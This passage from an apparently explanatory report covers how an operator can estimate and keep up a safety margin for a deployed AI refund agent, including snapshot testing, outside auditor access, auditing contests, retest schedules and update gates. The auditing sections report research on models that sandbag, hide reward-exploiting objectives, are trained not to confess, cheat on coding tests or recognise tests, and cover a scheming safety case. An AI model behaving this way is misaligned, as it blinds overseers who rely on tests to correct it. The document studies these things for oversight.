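The specimens sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they usually receive a higher dose. *XI.M31 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, part of the NRC's guidance for reactors running beyond their original licences, explains that operators can therefore test steel in the condition the wall will reach later. If a capsule receives neutrons at three times the wall's rate, its steel after 10 years resembles the wall's after 30. The capsule schedules assumed a 40-year licence, so a plant that runs longer may need spare capsules or specimens rebuilt from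 broken ones.

The shop can do something similar with frozen snapshots, saved copies of its agent that never serve customers. It would work as follows:

1. At release, save the agent's notes, system prompt and tool settings, along with the weights if the shop has them.
2. Whenever the live agent changes, give the snapshot the same update and the same new notes.
3. Replace the payment system and customer records with simulated ones.
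4. Every month, make a copy of the snapshot and stress it until it fails.

The shop could age a snapshot ahead of the live agent by adding notes three times as fast. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations became more common as an assistant's memory grew, so after four months the snapshot might show how the live agent will behave after twelve. The shop can also break the same snapshot hundreds of times, which it couldn't do with a piece of steel. But those tests all concern a single history, a limitation like the one the QMU reviewers described for identical devices. A shop that runs a separate agent for each region should test snapshots from several of those agents.

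The comparison is weakest on dose. Operators can measure how many neutrons a specimen has received, and experiments have established how a given dose affects steel. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an agent's experience, and one careless remark in its notes may matter more than 10,000 ordinary messages. A snapshot that ages three times as fast may therefore reach a condition that the live agent never does.

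It is also difficult to keep a snapshot in step with the live agent. If the snapshot answers customers' messages, its replies will soon differ from the real ones, and the customers' next messages will no longer fit the snapshot's conversation. Copying the live agent's notes avoids this, but the snapshot still lacks the live agent's surroundings. Simulated tools can be convincing, as OpenAI found in a study of coding sessions, but only when the simulator has detailed records of the real tools. The notes may also contain customers' personal details, and every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

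A shop that uses a closed model also cannot keep the old weights. Its snapshot and its live agent both send their requests to the provider, so the shop can test the notes with the current model but may not be able to go back to the model it had at release. It can still start saving the notes early. If it starts late, it will lack the earlier notes, just as a plant that puts new steel into its capsules after twenty years has no specimens with the vessel's history.

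### What outside testers may use

Testers who can only send queries and read the answers can run a proof test, and can find the breaking load if their attacks succeed. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access and argue that it is too limited for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss jailbreaks or backdoors that ordinary tests don't trigger. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A refusal may come from a robust model or from a filter that the next update removes, and the safety margin is very different in the two cases. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

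With access to the weights, testers can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of searching blindly. They can also fine-tune a copy to bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden. They can do both without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which outsiders run whatever tests they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Outsiders could also work on site in a secure room, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. So even if outsiders cannot copy a system themselves, they may still be able to test a copy until it breaks, as long as the developer makes one for them.

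*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results match how the system behaves in practice. This is a good reason to combine black-box queries with tests that break a copy of the weights. Breaking a copy shows how strong the model is, but an auditor has to query the complete system to find out whether its filters and memory make it stronger or weaker.

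In 2025, outside testers mostly received models to query before release. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It also arranged outside tests of GPT‑5 for risks such as deception and cyberattacks. Some testers received more than a model. METR, for example, had access to unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that October.

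Access widened in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they monitored AI use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that this kind of access has to start well before release, because some of the worst failures could happen while a developer is using a model internally. The risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by querying the final model.

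Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to let outside testers work inside the companies. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR on 15 October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares some of the terms, based on accounts from Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*), ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026) and two of the assessors, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

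| Tester and developer | Access | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff they speak to |
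| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and past test transcripts | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. The pilot still gives assessors more access than OpenAI's investigators had after the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that those investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

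Testers with good access may still be unable to publish all their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Similar redactions in a report on a safety margin would be especially damaging, because readers need the numbers of failures and trials to calculate the upper bound themselves.

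Even METR's access does not include customer data, so its staff cannot load a copy of Claude with the notes that a customer's agent has built up. The shop can do this for its own agent without the weights. It can give an outside tester a snapshot of the notes, with customers' personal details removed, and let the tester attack a copy of the agent through the provider's ordinary interface, if the provider's terms allow it.

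## Comparing and combining the three kinds of evidence

A provider can inspect its model, the shop can count its agent's failures, and an outside tester can attack a snapshot. The table compares these methods, using figures from the invented shop where available.

| | Inspection | Behavioural testing | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Weights or activations | Failure rate in ordinary use | Load at which the system fails |
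| Access needed | Weights, or a developer who runs the tests | Queries, plus live records for a sample of real tasks | Queries, plus weights for fine-tuning or perturbation |
| Smallest change seen | Any change in the weights, but harm only from a misalignment rate of about 6% | A rise from 4 to about 13 failures per 100,000 tasks | A fall from 240 hours per break to about 50, with 20 trials |
| Typical false reassurance | The harmful change lies outside the directions the probe reads | No task in the sample triggers the failure, or the model recognises the test | Testers never try the kind of pressure that works |
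| Cost | About 100 prompts per check, after a calibration that may take millions of tasks | Hundreds of thousands of graded tasks | Hundreds of hours of skilled attack |
| Result | A sign of change, or a rough failure rate after calibration | A margin at the present load | A margin in units of load, or a minimum if nothing breaks |

An operator that can use only one method should usually count failures, because calculating the safety factor requires a failure rate. Inspection is quick enough to repeat after every update, so operators can use it to decide when the slower tests are worth running.

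### Auditing contests

In an auditing contest, one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its training reward.

The auditors did worse in a contest run by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave three or four auditors five models to classify. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they concealed abilities during tests. The other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, and classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys. With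 up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

The contest shows that skilled people with plenty of access can fail, but not that their methods are worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. Fine-tuning was the most useful technique, because a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the decoys too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

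*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the contest thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor could write 25,000 tokens per investigation and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time.

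| Tool added to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues many different raw texts | Queries | 58.0% |
| The model writes many messages as if it were the user | Queries | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies many different openings for the model's replies | Queries | 51.6% |
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

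In the top three rows, a helper model wrote the varied inputs, and without it the same techniques did no better than chat alone. On the easiest models to audit, the five inspection tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the average by almost 4 percentage points. On the hardest type of model, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

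Inspection may look weak here partly because an auditor can often learn how a model behaves by asking it good questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any inspection tool. When they were missing or false, the best inspection tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Inspection is therefore most useful when testers cannot trust what a model says about itself, but even then the gain was small.

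The planted flaws may also make a contest unrealistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant a flaw can damage the rest of the model. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. One inspection tool, which reads a model's unfinished predictions layer by layer, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests damaged test models may have made some inspection tools look worse than they are. The researchers also audited 163 models with planted medical biases. Inspection helped the auditor find a racial bias, but pushing the activations towards honesty made an age bias harder to find.

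Unlike most of these auditors, a tester looking for drift can compare the system with its release version. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a situation closer to this one. Its auditing agent had the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and caught about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs with a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, if one update in a hundred were harmful, only about a third of the alarms would be real.

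The contests measure whether an auditor can name a flaw, but an operator needs to know more than that to estimate a margin. Even with the best tool in *AuditBench*, 42% of investigations failed. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an update introduced a hidden flaw, and an audit with that miss rate finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 10%.

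### When the methods disagree

Inspection, behavioural testing and stress testing measure different things, so results that seem to conflict can all be correct. When this happens, the shop needs to identify the possible explanations and choose a test that distinguishes between them. Until that test is done, it should act on the result that gives the smallest safety margin.

Suppose an update changes a probe's readings but the agent fails no more often. The change may be harmless, since ordinary fine-tuning also moves activations, or the update may have made the probe less reliable. The behavioural test may also have missed a harmful change, as with Kaplan's models, whose drift was much larger with reasoning switched off. The shop should check the probe against the prompts that defined it, then ask the agent the frozen questions in every setting that customers use. It should also write new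 questions about whatever the probe reacted to.

One *AuditBench* model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. When it also had a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The tool pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. The same tool did not help with a model that cheated on programming tests. It pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating.

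Ordinary failures can also become more common while the agent's resistance to attack stays the same. For the shop, this would mean 9 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks instead of 4, but still 240 hours per break. The likely causes are harder requests, a faulty tool or a change in the grader. To find the cause, testers can run the release version and the current one on the same recent requests and grade both with the same grader. If the release version now fails as often as the current one, the requests or the grader have changed, and regrading the old answers will show which. If only the current version fails more often, the agent has drifted. If the requests or the agent have changed, the safety factor really has fallen, and the agent's resistance to attack does not make up for it.

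An agent's strength can fall while its ordinary failures stay the same, because a clean record shows only that the agent withstands present loads. The agent could also seem weaker because its attackers have improved. To tell which has happened, the same people should attack the earlier and current versions without knowing which is which. If the current version breaks sooner, the shop has lost margin and should not wait for its failure count to rise. It should next test the agent at loads slightly above the heaviest in its records, to find out how close customers' use already is to the breaking point.

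### How much old evidence still counts

Three months after release, the shop found 9 harmful actions in 100,000 tasks. It also has the release test, with 8 in 200,000. If it gives the release data a weight w between 0 and 1, the combined evidence is

failures = 9 + 8w

tasks = 100,000 + 200,000w

With w = 0.25, that makes 11 failures in 150,000 tasks. The upper bound for a count of 11 is 18.2, which is 12.1 per 100,000 tasks. Dividing the limit of 20 by 12.1 gives a safety factor of 1.65. The last column of the table shows the largest number of harmful actions that the later test could have contained without pushing the safety factor below 1.

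| Weight of release data | Failures | Tasks | Upper bound per 100,000 | Safety factor | Most later failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100,000 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 150,000 | 12.1 | 1.65 | 18 |
| 1 | 17 | 300,000 | 8.5 | 2.35 | 39 |

Giving the release data full weight nearly doubles the safety factor, mostly because the failure rate was lower at release rather than because the sample is larger. If the release test had found failures at the later rate of 9 per 100,000, full weight would have raised the factor only to 1.6. Full weight is dangerous because, as the last column shows, the shop could have found 39 harmful actions in the later 100,000 tasks, almost twice its limit, and still calculated a factor of 1.

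Whoever wants to use the old evidence should have to justify the weight they give it. In the shop, this is probably the team that runs the agent. The team should give its reasons before the new results arrive, and someone outside the team should check them. The drift test's non-significant result does not justify giving the old evidence full weight, because the test was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate.

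A better justification starts from what changed. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) points out that a change in a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence, so developers have to check which claims each piece still supports. For example, if the shop replaces only its payment tool, its old data on refunds may be useless while its old data on leaked addresses is still valid. Replacing the model would cast doubt on both sets of data.

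Researchers who assess self-driving vehicles have the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle with a safe record in autumn and winter that will now drive in spring and summer. An assessor may have good reason to believe the new conditions are no worse, but this is still a belief. Industrial rules requiring a changed system to be no worse than the old one do not specify how much weight such a belief deserves.

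Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to use the belief cautiously. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the calculation takes the worst case among all the probability distributions that fit it, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. Suppose the provider updates the model just after release, and the shop is 90% sure that the failure rate is still no higher than 7.2 per 100,000, the upper bound at release. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit of 20. After n clean tasks, the odds that the agent is over its limit are at most

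(0.1 / 0.9) × e^(−n × (20 − 7.2) / 100,000)

The probability falls to 5% after about 5,800 clean tasks, compared with the 15,000 that the rule of three requires without any earlier evidence. If the shop were only 70% sure, it would need about 16,400 clean tasks, so the earlier evidence would not reduce the testing needed. By Laplace's rule of succession, eight harmless updates in a row would justify 90% confidence that the next one would be harmless, if it resembled the others.

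Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply this kind of inference to vehicles that their operator introduces in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises their method, "confidence bootstrapping". The operator limits the risk at first, and each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. The predictions become more favourable as the record grows. The shop could do the same by having staff approve every refund for the first 5,800 tasks after an update, or about five days of traffic. The staff would have to record every bad refund the agent attempted, because otherwise the record would omit the errors they caught.

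### Combining the evidence in an event tree

An event tree divides possible events into branches, each with an estimated probability and failure rate. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) use one in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* to estimate an image-recognition system's accuracy during operation, without needing labels for the new images.

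A detector flags images that look unlike the training data. Because it makes mistakes, the researchers correct the share it flags, which amounts to rearranging the formula for grader errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

They then multiply the share of familiar images by the system's accuracy on them, do the same for unfamiliar images, and add the results.

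One of the researchers' cases is software that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel). Suppose the detector flags 40% of images as unfamiliar, catching 80% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flagging 30% of the familiar ones. The true share of unfamiliar images is then 20%. The software was accurate on 87% of familiar test images and on 33% to 74% of unfamiliar ones, depending on which hospital data the researchers used. Estimated overall accuracy is therefore between 76% and 84%.

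That range can change the decision. The researchers use illustrative costs of $635 for an examination and a further $6,100 for a missed polyp. The average cost per patient is then about $2,090 at 76% accuracy and about $1,590 at 84%. They suggest $1,925 as the highest tolerable risk, which is roughly the cost of having a clinician check every case. The software is therefore too risky or acceptable depending on which hospital's images the operator used for calibration, even with the same detector and the same share of unfamiliar images.

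Across five datasets, the accuracy estimates were usually within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were generally better than the figure usually quoted, which is accuracy on familiar images, except when unfamiliar images were rare. Estimates this close are useful for a system that fails on one image in five, but an error of 1 percentage point is 1,000 failures per 100,000, which is fifty times the shop's limit.

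The shop can still use the same structure with its own figures. Suppose a probe monitors the agent's activations for signs that a customer is pressing hard, and flags 1.1% of tasks. It catches 90% of such tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so the corrected share is about 0.11%. The proof test of 59 clean trials showed that the agent fails under that pressure less than 5% of the time, which adds at most 5.6 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks. Other tasks add at most 7.2, the bound from the release test. The total is 12.8, and the safety factor is 1.6. (Adding two 95% bounds leaves at least 90% confidence in the total, before allowing for errors in the probe.)

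This calculation combines inspection, behavioural testing and stress testing, but it is very sensitive to the probe's false-alarm rate. If that rate is 0.8% instead of 1%, the share of high-pressure tasks triples to 0.34%, the total rises to 24 harmful actions per 100,000, and the safety factor falls to 0.83. The shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, or have people check a sample of the flagged tasks. It could also add branches for other situations, as *CUBICS* (2026) does by keeping a separate failure probability for each situation a system meets, but each branch would need enough data of its own.

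### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose two tests each miss 10% of harmful updates. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful updates will get past both. But suppose both tests use a grader that doesn't recognise one type of harm, and that type accounts for 5% of harmful updates. Then about 5.3% will get past both, even if their other misses are independent. Adding more tests with the same grader can't bring the figure below 5%.

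Methods that look very different can share a grader. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their internal monitor against labels from GPT-4o, so the monitor would probably miss any harm that GPT-4o misses. If a shop then graded its ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, the monitor and the failure count could agree because both missed the same harms. Shared prompts can cause the same problem. A probe and a behavioural test that both use English questions about refunds may miss the same failure in Spanish.

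Different methods can also raise the same false alarm. In the sandbagging contest, the decoys' odd habits made their transcripts look suspicious and set off the probes. An auditor who counted these as two independent signs of sandbagging would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume separately written programs fail independently, and the same applies to separate tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) share the objection in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, but have little doubt that adding a separately developed second component makes a system more reliable. The second component may therefore improve safety a lot but add much less to anyone's confidence in the system.

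Bloomfield and Rushby also judge that random testing and red-teaming of AI systems "deliver very low confidence". This criticism is fair if the standard is one failure in a billion hours, but too harsh for the shop's limit of 20 per 100,000, which a few hundred thousand representative tasks can support. More useful to the shop is their distinction between what a test measures and what its owner wants to claim. The shop's grader found 8 failures in 200,000 test tasks, and the shop wants to claim that customers face fewer than 20 per 100,000. To support that claim, it has to argue that the grader catches the failures and that the test tasks resemble real ones. If a second test relies on the same argument, its agreement with the first doesn't support that argument.

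To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing down specific doubts, which they call defeaters. The safety case is complete only when its owners have refuted each one or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. The shop might write "the grader misses addresses in attached files", then test this by planting such leaks and checking whether any method catches them. It can also plant about 60 varied failures and count those that every method misses. If that count is zero, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the methods together miss fewer than 5% of failures like the planted ones.

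Testers can reduce shared blind spots by using different graders, prompts and people, but they should also keep the investigations separate at first. In *AuditBench*, an auditor with both chat and summaries of automated conversations identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for an auditor with chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. It relied too heavily on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions of its own. An auditor that finished the chat investigation before reading the summaries might have found both behaviours more often.

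## How long an estimate stays good and what to do when the margin is thin

The shop's result describes the agent as it was during the tests, however carefully the shop combines its evidence. The agent may have changed since then, so the shop has to decide when to test again and what to do if the new result is worse. Engineers have long had a way to schedule inspections of metal parts that slowly crack.

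### Inspection intervals

Engineers estimate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size that an inspection will reliably find to the size at which the part could fail. They then set the interval between inspections to a fraction of that time, often a half or a third. Suppose a crack in an aircraft part takes 6,000 flights to grow from 2 millimetres, when inspectors can detect it, to 20 millimetres, when the part could fail. If they inspect every 3,000 flights, they have two chances to find it in time.

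The shop has much less room. Its limit is 20 failures per 100,000 tasks, but its test of 100,000 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting drift only once the failure rate reaches about 13 per 100,000. From there, a further rise of about 50% would bring the rate to the limit.

Engineers can also predict how fast a crack will grow because they have measured growth in the same metal under known loads, whereas the shop has only two failure counts.

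### The shop's retest date

In the invented example, the agent's failure rate rose from 4 per 100,000 tasks at release to 9 three months later, a factor of 2.25. If the rate keeps multiplying by the same factor g every three months, the time left before it reaches the limit is

time left = 3 months × ln(limit / present rate) / ln(g)

If the present rate is 9, the agent would reach the limit in about three months. But the rate could be as high as the upper bound of 15.7, in which case the agent would reach the limit in 27 days.

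The growth factor is very uncertain too. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.9, a slight improvement, to 5.7.

| Growth in three months | Time to the limit from 9 | Time to the limit from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.9 | Never | Never |
| × 2.25 | 90 days | 27 days |
| × 5.7 | 42 days | 13 days |

The growth pattern is also a guess, because two tests are not enough to tell whether the rate multiplies or rises by a fixed amount. If it rises by 5 per 100,000 every three months, the agent will reach the limit in 6.6 months from a rate of 9 per 100,000, or in 2.6 months from 15.7.

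Following the engineers' rule, the shop halves the 27 days and retests after about two weeks. If it made the estimate on 1 April, the retest is due by 14 April. In the table's worst case, the agent would reach its limit at about the same time. That case combines two pessimistic figures, so it is unlikely, but the shop has no data to rule it out.

Live traffic is too slow for this retest because two weeks bring only about 15,000 tasks, in which an agent that fails 9 times per 100,000 would produce one or two failures. Testers would have to replay recent requests with simulated tools. At 100,000 tasks every two weeks, they would run 2.6 million a year, more than six times as many as customers bring. A larger test allows a longer interval, but four times the work only doubles it. With 400,000 tasks and the same observed rate, the upper bound would be 11.9 per 100,000 and the next retest would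 be due after four weeks. The shop may find it cheaper to restrict the agent until it has fixed whatever causes the extra failures.

Testers should also record when each failure happened. If the 9 failures came from all the live traffic since release, 9 per 100,000 is an average over three months. If the rate grew exponentially from 4 at a steady pace, it would have reached about 17 by the end of that period, and the agent would reach its limit ten days later.

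### Calendar triggers and event triggers

These calculations assume the failure rate grows gradually, but an update can remove the whole margin in one step. Suppose the shop's provider changes the model on 2 April and the failure rate jumps to 40 per 100,000. By the retest on 14 April, the agent will have taken about five harmful actions instead of one. With a test every three months, it could take 40 harmful actions before anyone checked. A shorter interval limits the damage but cannot prevent it, so the shop also needs event triggers, which are changes or incidents that require a new test regardless of the schedule.

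The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the voluntary EU code that requires a safety margin under Measure 4.1, uses both kinds of trigger. Under Measure 1.2, developers run quick evaluations at trigger points they define, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, the number of people with access or the tools a model can use. Under Measure 1.3, they review their whole risk framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

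Measure 7.6 comes closest to a retest rule for a particular model. It requires developers to update their report to the EU's AI Office if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include new tools, new uses, a near miss involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. Developers also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

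A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. But testing is the only way to know that the model's tendencies have not changed, so a developer that relies on this exemption needs a recent drift test.

The shop could adapt this list by retesting its agent after an alarm from a model identity check, a new tool, a higher refund cap, an edit to the system prompt or a popular post about tricking the agent. The agent's memory needs its own trigger, such as every doubling of its notes, because it grows without anyone deciding to change anything.

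### Safety buffers

A developer can also base its test schedule on a buffer below the dangerous level. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, it said it would test models often enough to be warned before they reached a critical capability level, the point at which a model could play a part in severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold below that level and assumes that if a model stays under the threshold, no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. It has said it may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

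The longer the interval between tests, the larger the buffer must be. If the shop's failure rate could grow 5.7-fold in three months and it tests only that often, it needs an alert threshold of 20 / 5.7, or 3.5 per 100,000, which is below the rate at release. If it tests every two weeks, the rate could grow at most 1.3-fold between tests, so the threshold can rise to 15.3. The shop's present upper bound of 15.7 is just above that threshold.

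*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions the assumption behind the buffer. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the argument, a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and Gemini did not have both. The reviewers asked how long this would remain true, since that awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, and the developer is therefore working to increase them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

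A good objection to a buffer based on past progress is that a developer may put more effort into exactly the abilities that use up its buffer, whereas cracks grow regardless of what anyone wants. The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with memory and tools. Without that information, nobody can decide which changes should trigger a new test.

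In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of capability level, the tracked capability level, to some domains of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the updated framework, considers the addition an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability. If the company can decide when its buffer has become too small, outsiders need to see the growth estimate behind that decision.

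### Expiry dates for evidence

Test results can also be given expiry dates. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that records, for every test result, the exact configuration tested, the owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and the parts of the system the result depends on. When a part changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and the importance of the part.

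| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until testers repeat the test, though it can support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline. Permission to operate cannot last longer than the evidence it depends on.

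Srivastava's worked example is also a refund agent with invented data. A major model update invalidates results that depend critically on the model but does not affect results that are independent of it. This would save the shop a lot of testing, since a new payment tool might require it to retest refunds but not address leaks.

The table's column headings are a weakness because a change that looks tiny can have a large effect. In *The Memory Trap*, a single note in an agent's memory was enough to make the agent skip most of the necessary checks. Many tiny changes can also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model this, and he recommends a limit on the total change. He describes the table as illustrative and has not tested whether the register leads to better decisions.

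Aviation instead judges a change by whether it affects the link between a tool's output and the safety objective, not by how small it looks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules in DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if nothing relevant has changed. If only its operating environment has changed, the applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, it needs a new approval, but the applicant can use an impact analysis to show which earlier evidence still holds.

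The aviation rule would handle the agent's note better, because the shop would have to show that the note made no difference. But a customer of a closed model often cannot see a change, let alone show that it was harmless. Zietsman calls the comparison a structural analogy and uses it to promote his own framework for AI governance documents. Even so, treating evidence as invalid after a change until someone shows otherwise seems the right default for a system whose small changes can have large effects.

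Scheduled retests are still useful for changes that nobody notices. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues that the time between tests should depend on how fast the evidence decays, not on convention. As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah model confidence in a decision as falling exponentially with time, though they concede that real decay often comes in jumps.

A similar curve follows from jumps if they arrive at random. Suppose a provider makes r unannounced changes a year, and each has a probability q of removing the margin. The chance that the margin survives t years is

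e^(−r × q × t)

Chauvin and colleagues flagged an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and 2.2 at the provider Fireworks. If we guess that one change in ten removes the margin, the chance that the margin remains falls to 95% after about seven months at the average rate and after less than three months at the Fireworks rate. Their method probably missed small changes, so the true periods may be shorter. For an agent with a thin margin, these periods are upper limits on the time between tests, and the shop's two-week retest still applies.

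### Update gates

It is better to test an update before release than to discover its effects afterwards. An update gate blocks a new version until it passes a fixed set of tests. Measure 7.6 of the EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, contains one. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report must complete a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

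Businesses that use models can set up their own gates for updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a process in which a business writes down what it requires of a model, groups its tests by type of risk, and reviews any update that falls short in even one group. A coding assistant might have to pass more than 95% of database tests, format every data file correctly and produce no security violations.

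The researchers tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. They suggest the service had changed without notice, but they also saw identical prompts pass and fail by chance, so one failure is weak evidence of an update. The sample is far too small for a limit like the shop's. Even if all 125 runs had passed and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.4%, or 2,400 per 100,000.

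A gate works only if the shop can choose when to switch versions. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, customers are already using the new version when the tests begin. The shop should therefore ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and send a small share of its traffic to each new version before switching completely. If a fixed version isn't available, the best it can do is run the gate's tests as soon as an identity check raises an alarm.

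### Responses fixed in advance

A retest is of little use if the shop has not already decided what to do with the result. After a bad test, people have strong reasons to argue that the sample was unusual or that the next update will fix the problem. They can agree on a response more easily before they know whom it will burden.

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose software reads road signs while a second program estimates how accurate those readings are in current conditions. When estimated accuracy is above 70%, the vehicle drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it has a lower top speed, which gives it more time to read each sign. Below 40%, it hands control to a person or stops.

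The shop could use a longer scale. The thresholds are again invented.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Safety factor of 2 or more | Keep to the routine schedule |
| Safety factor between 1 and 2 | Test more, by the calculated retest date |
| Safety factor below 1 | Restrict use: staff approve every refund |
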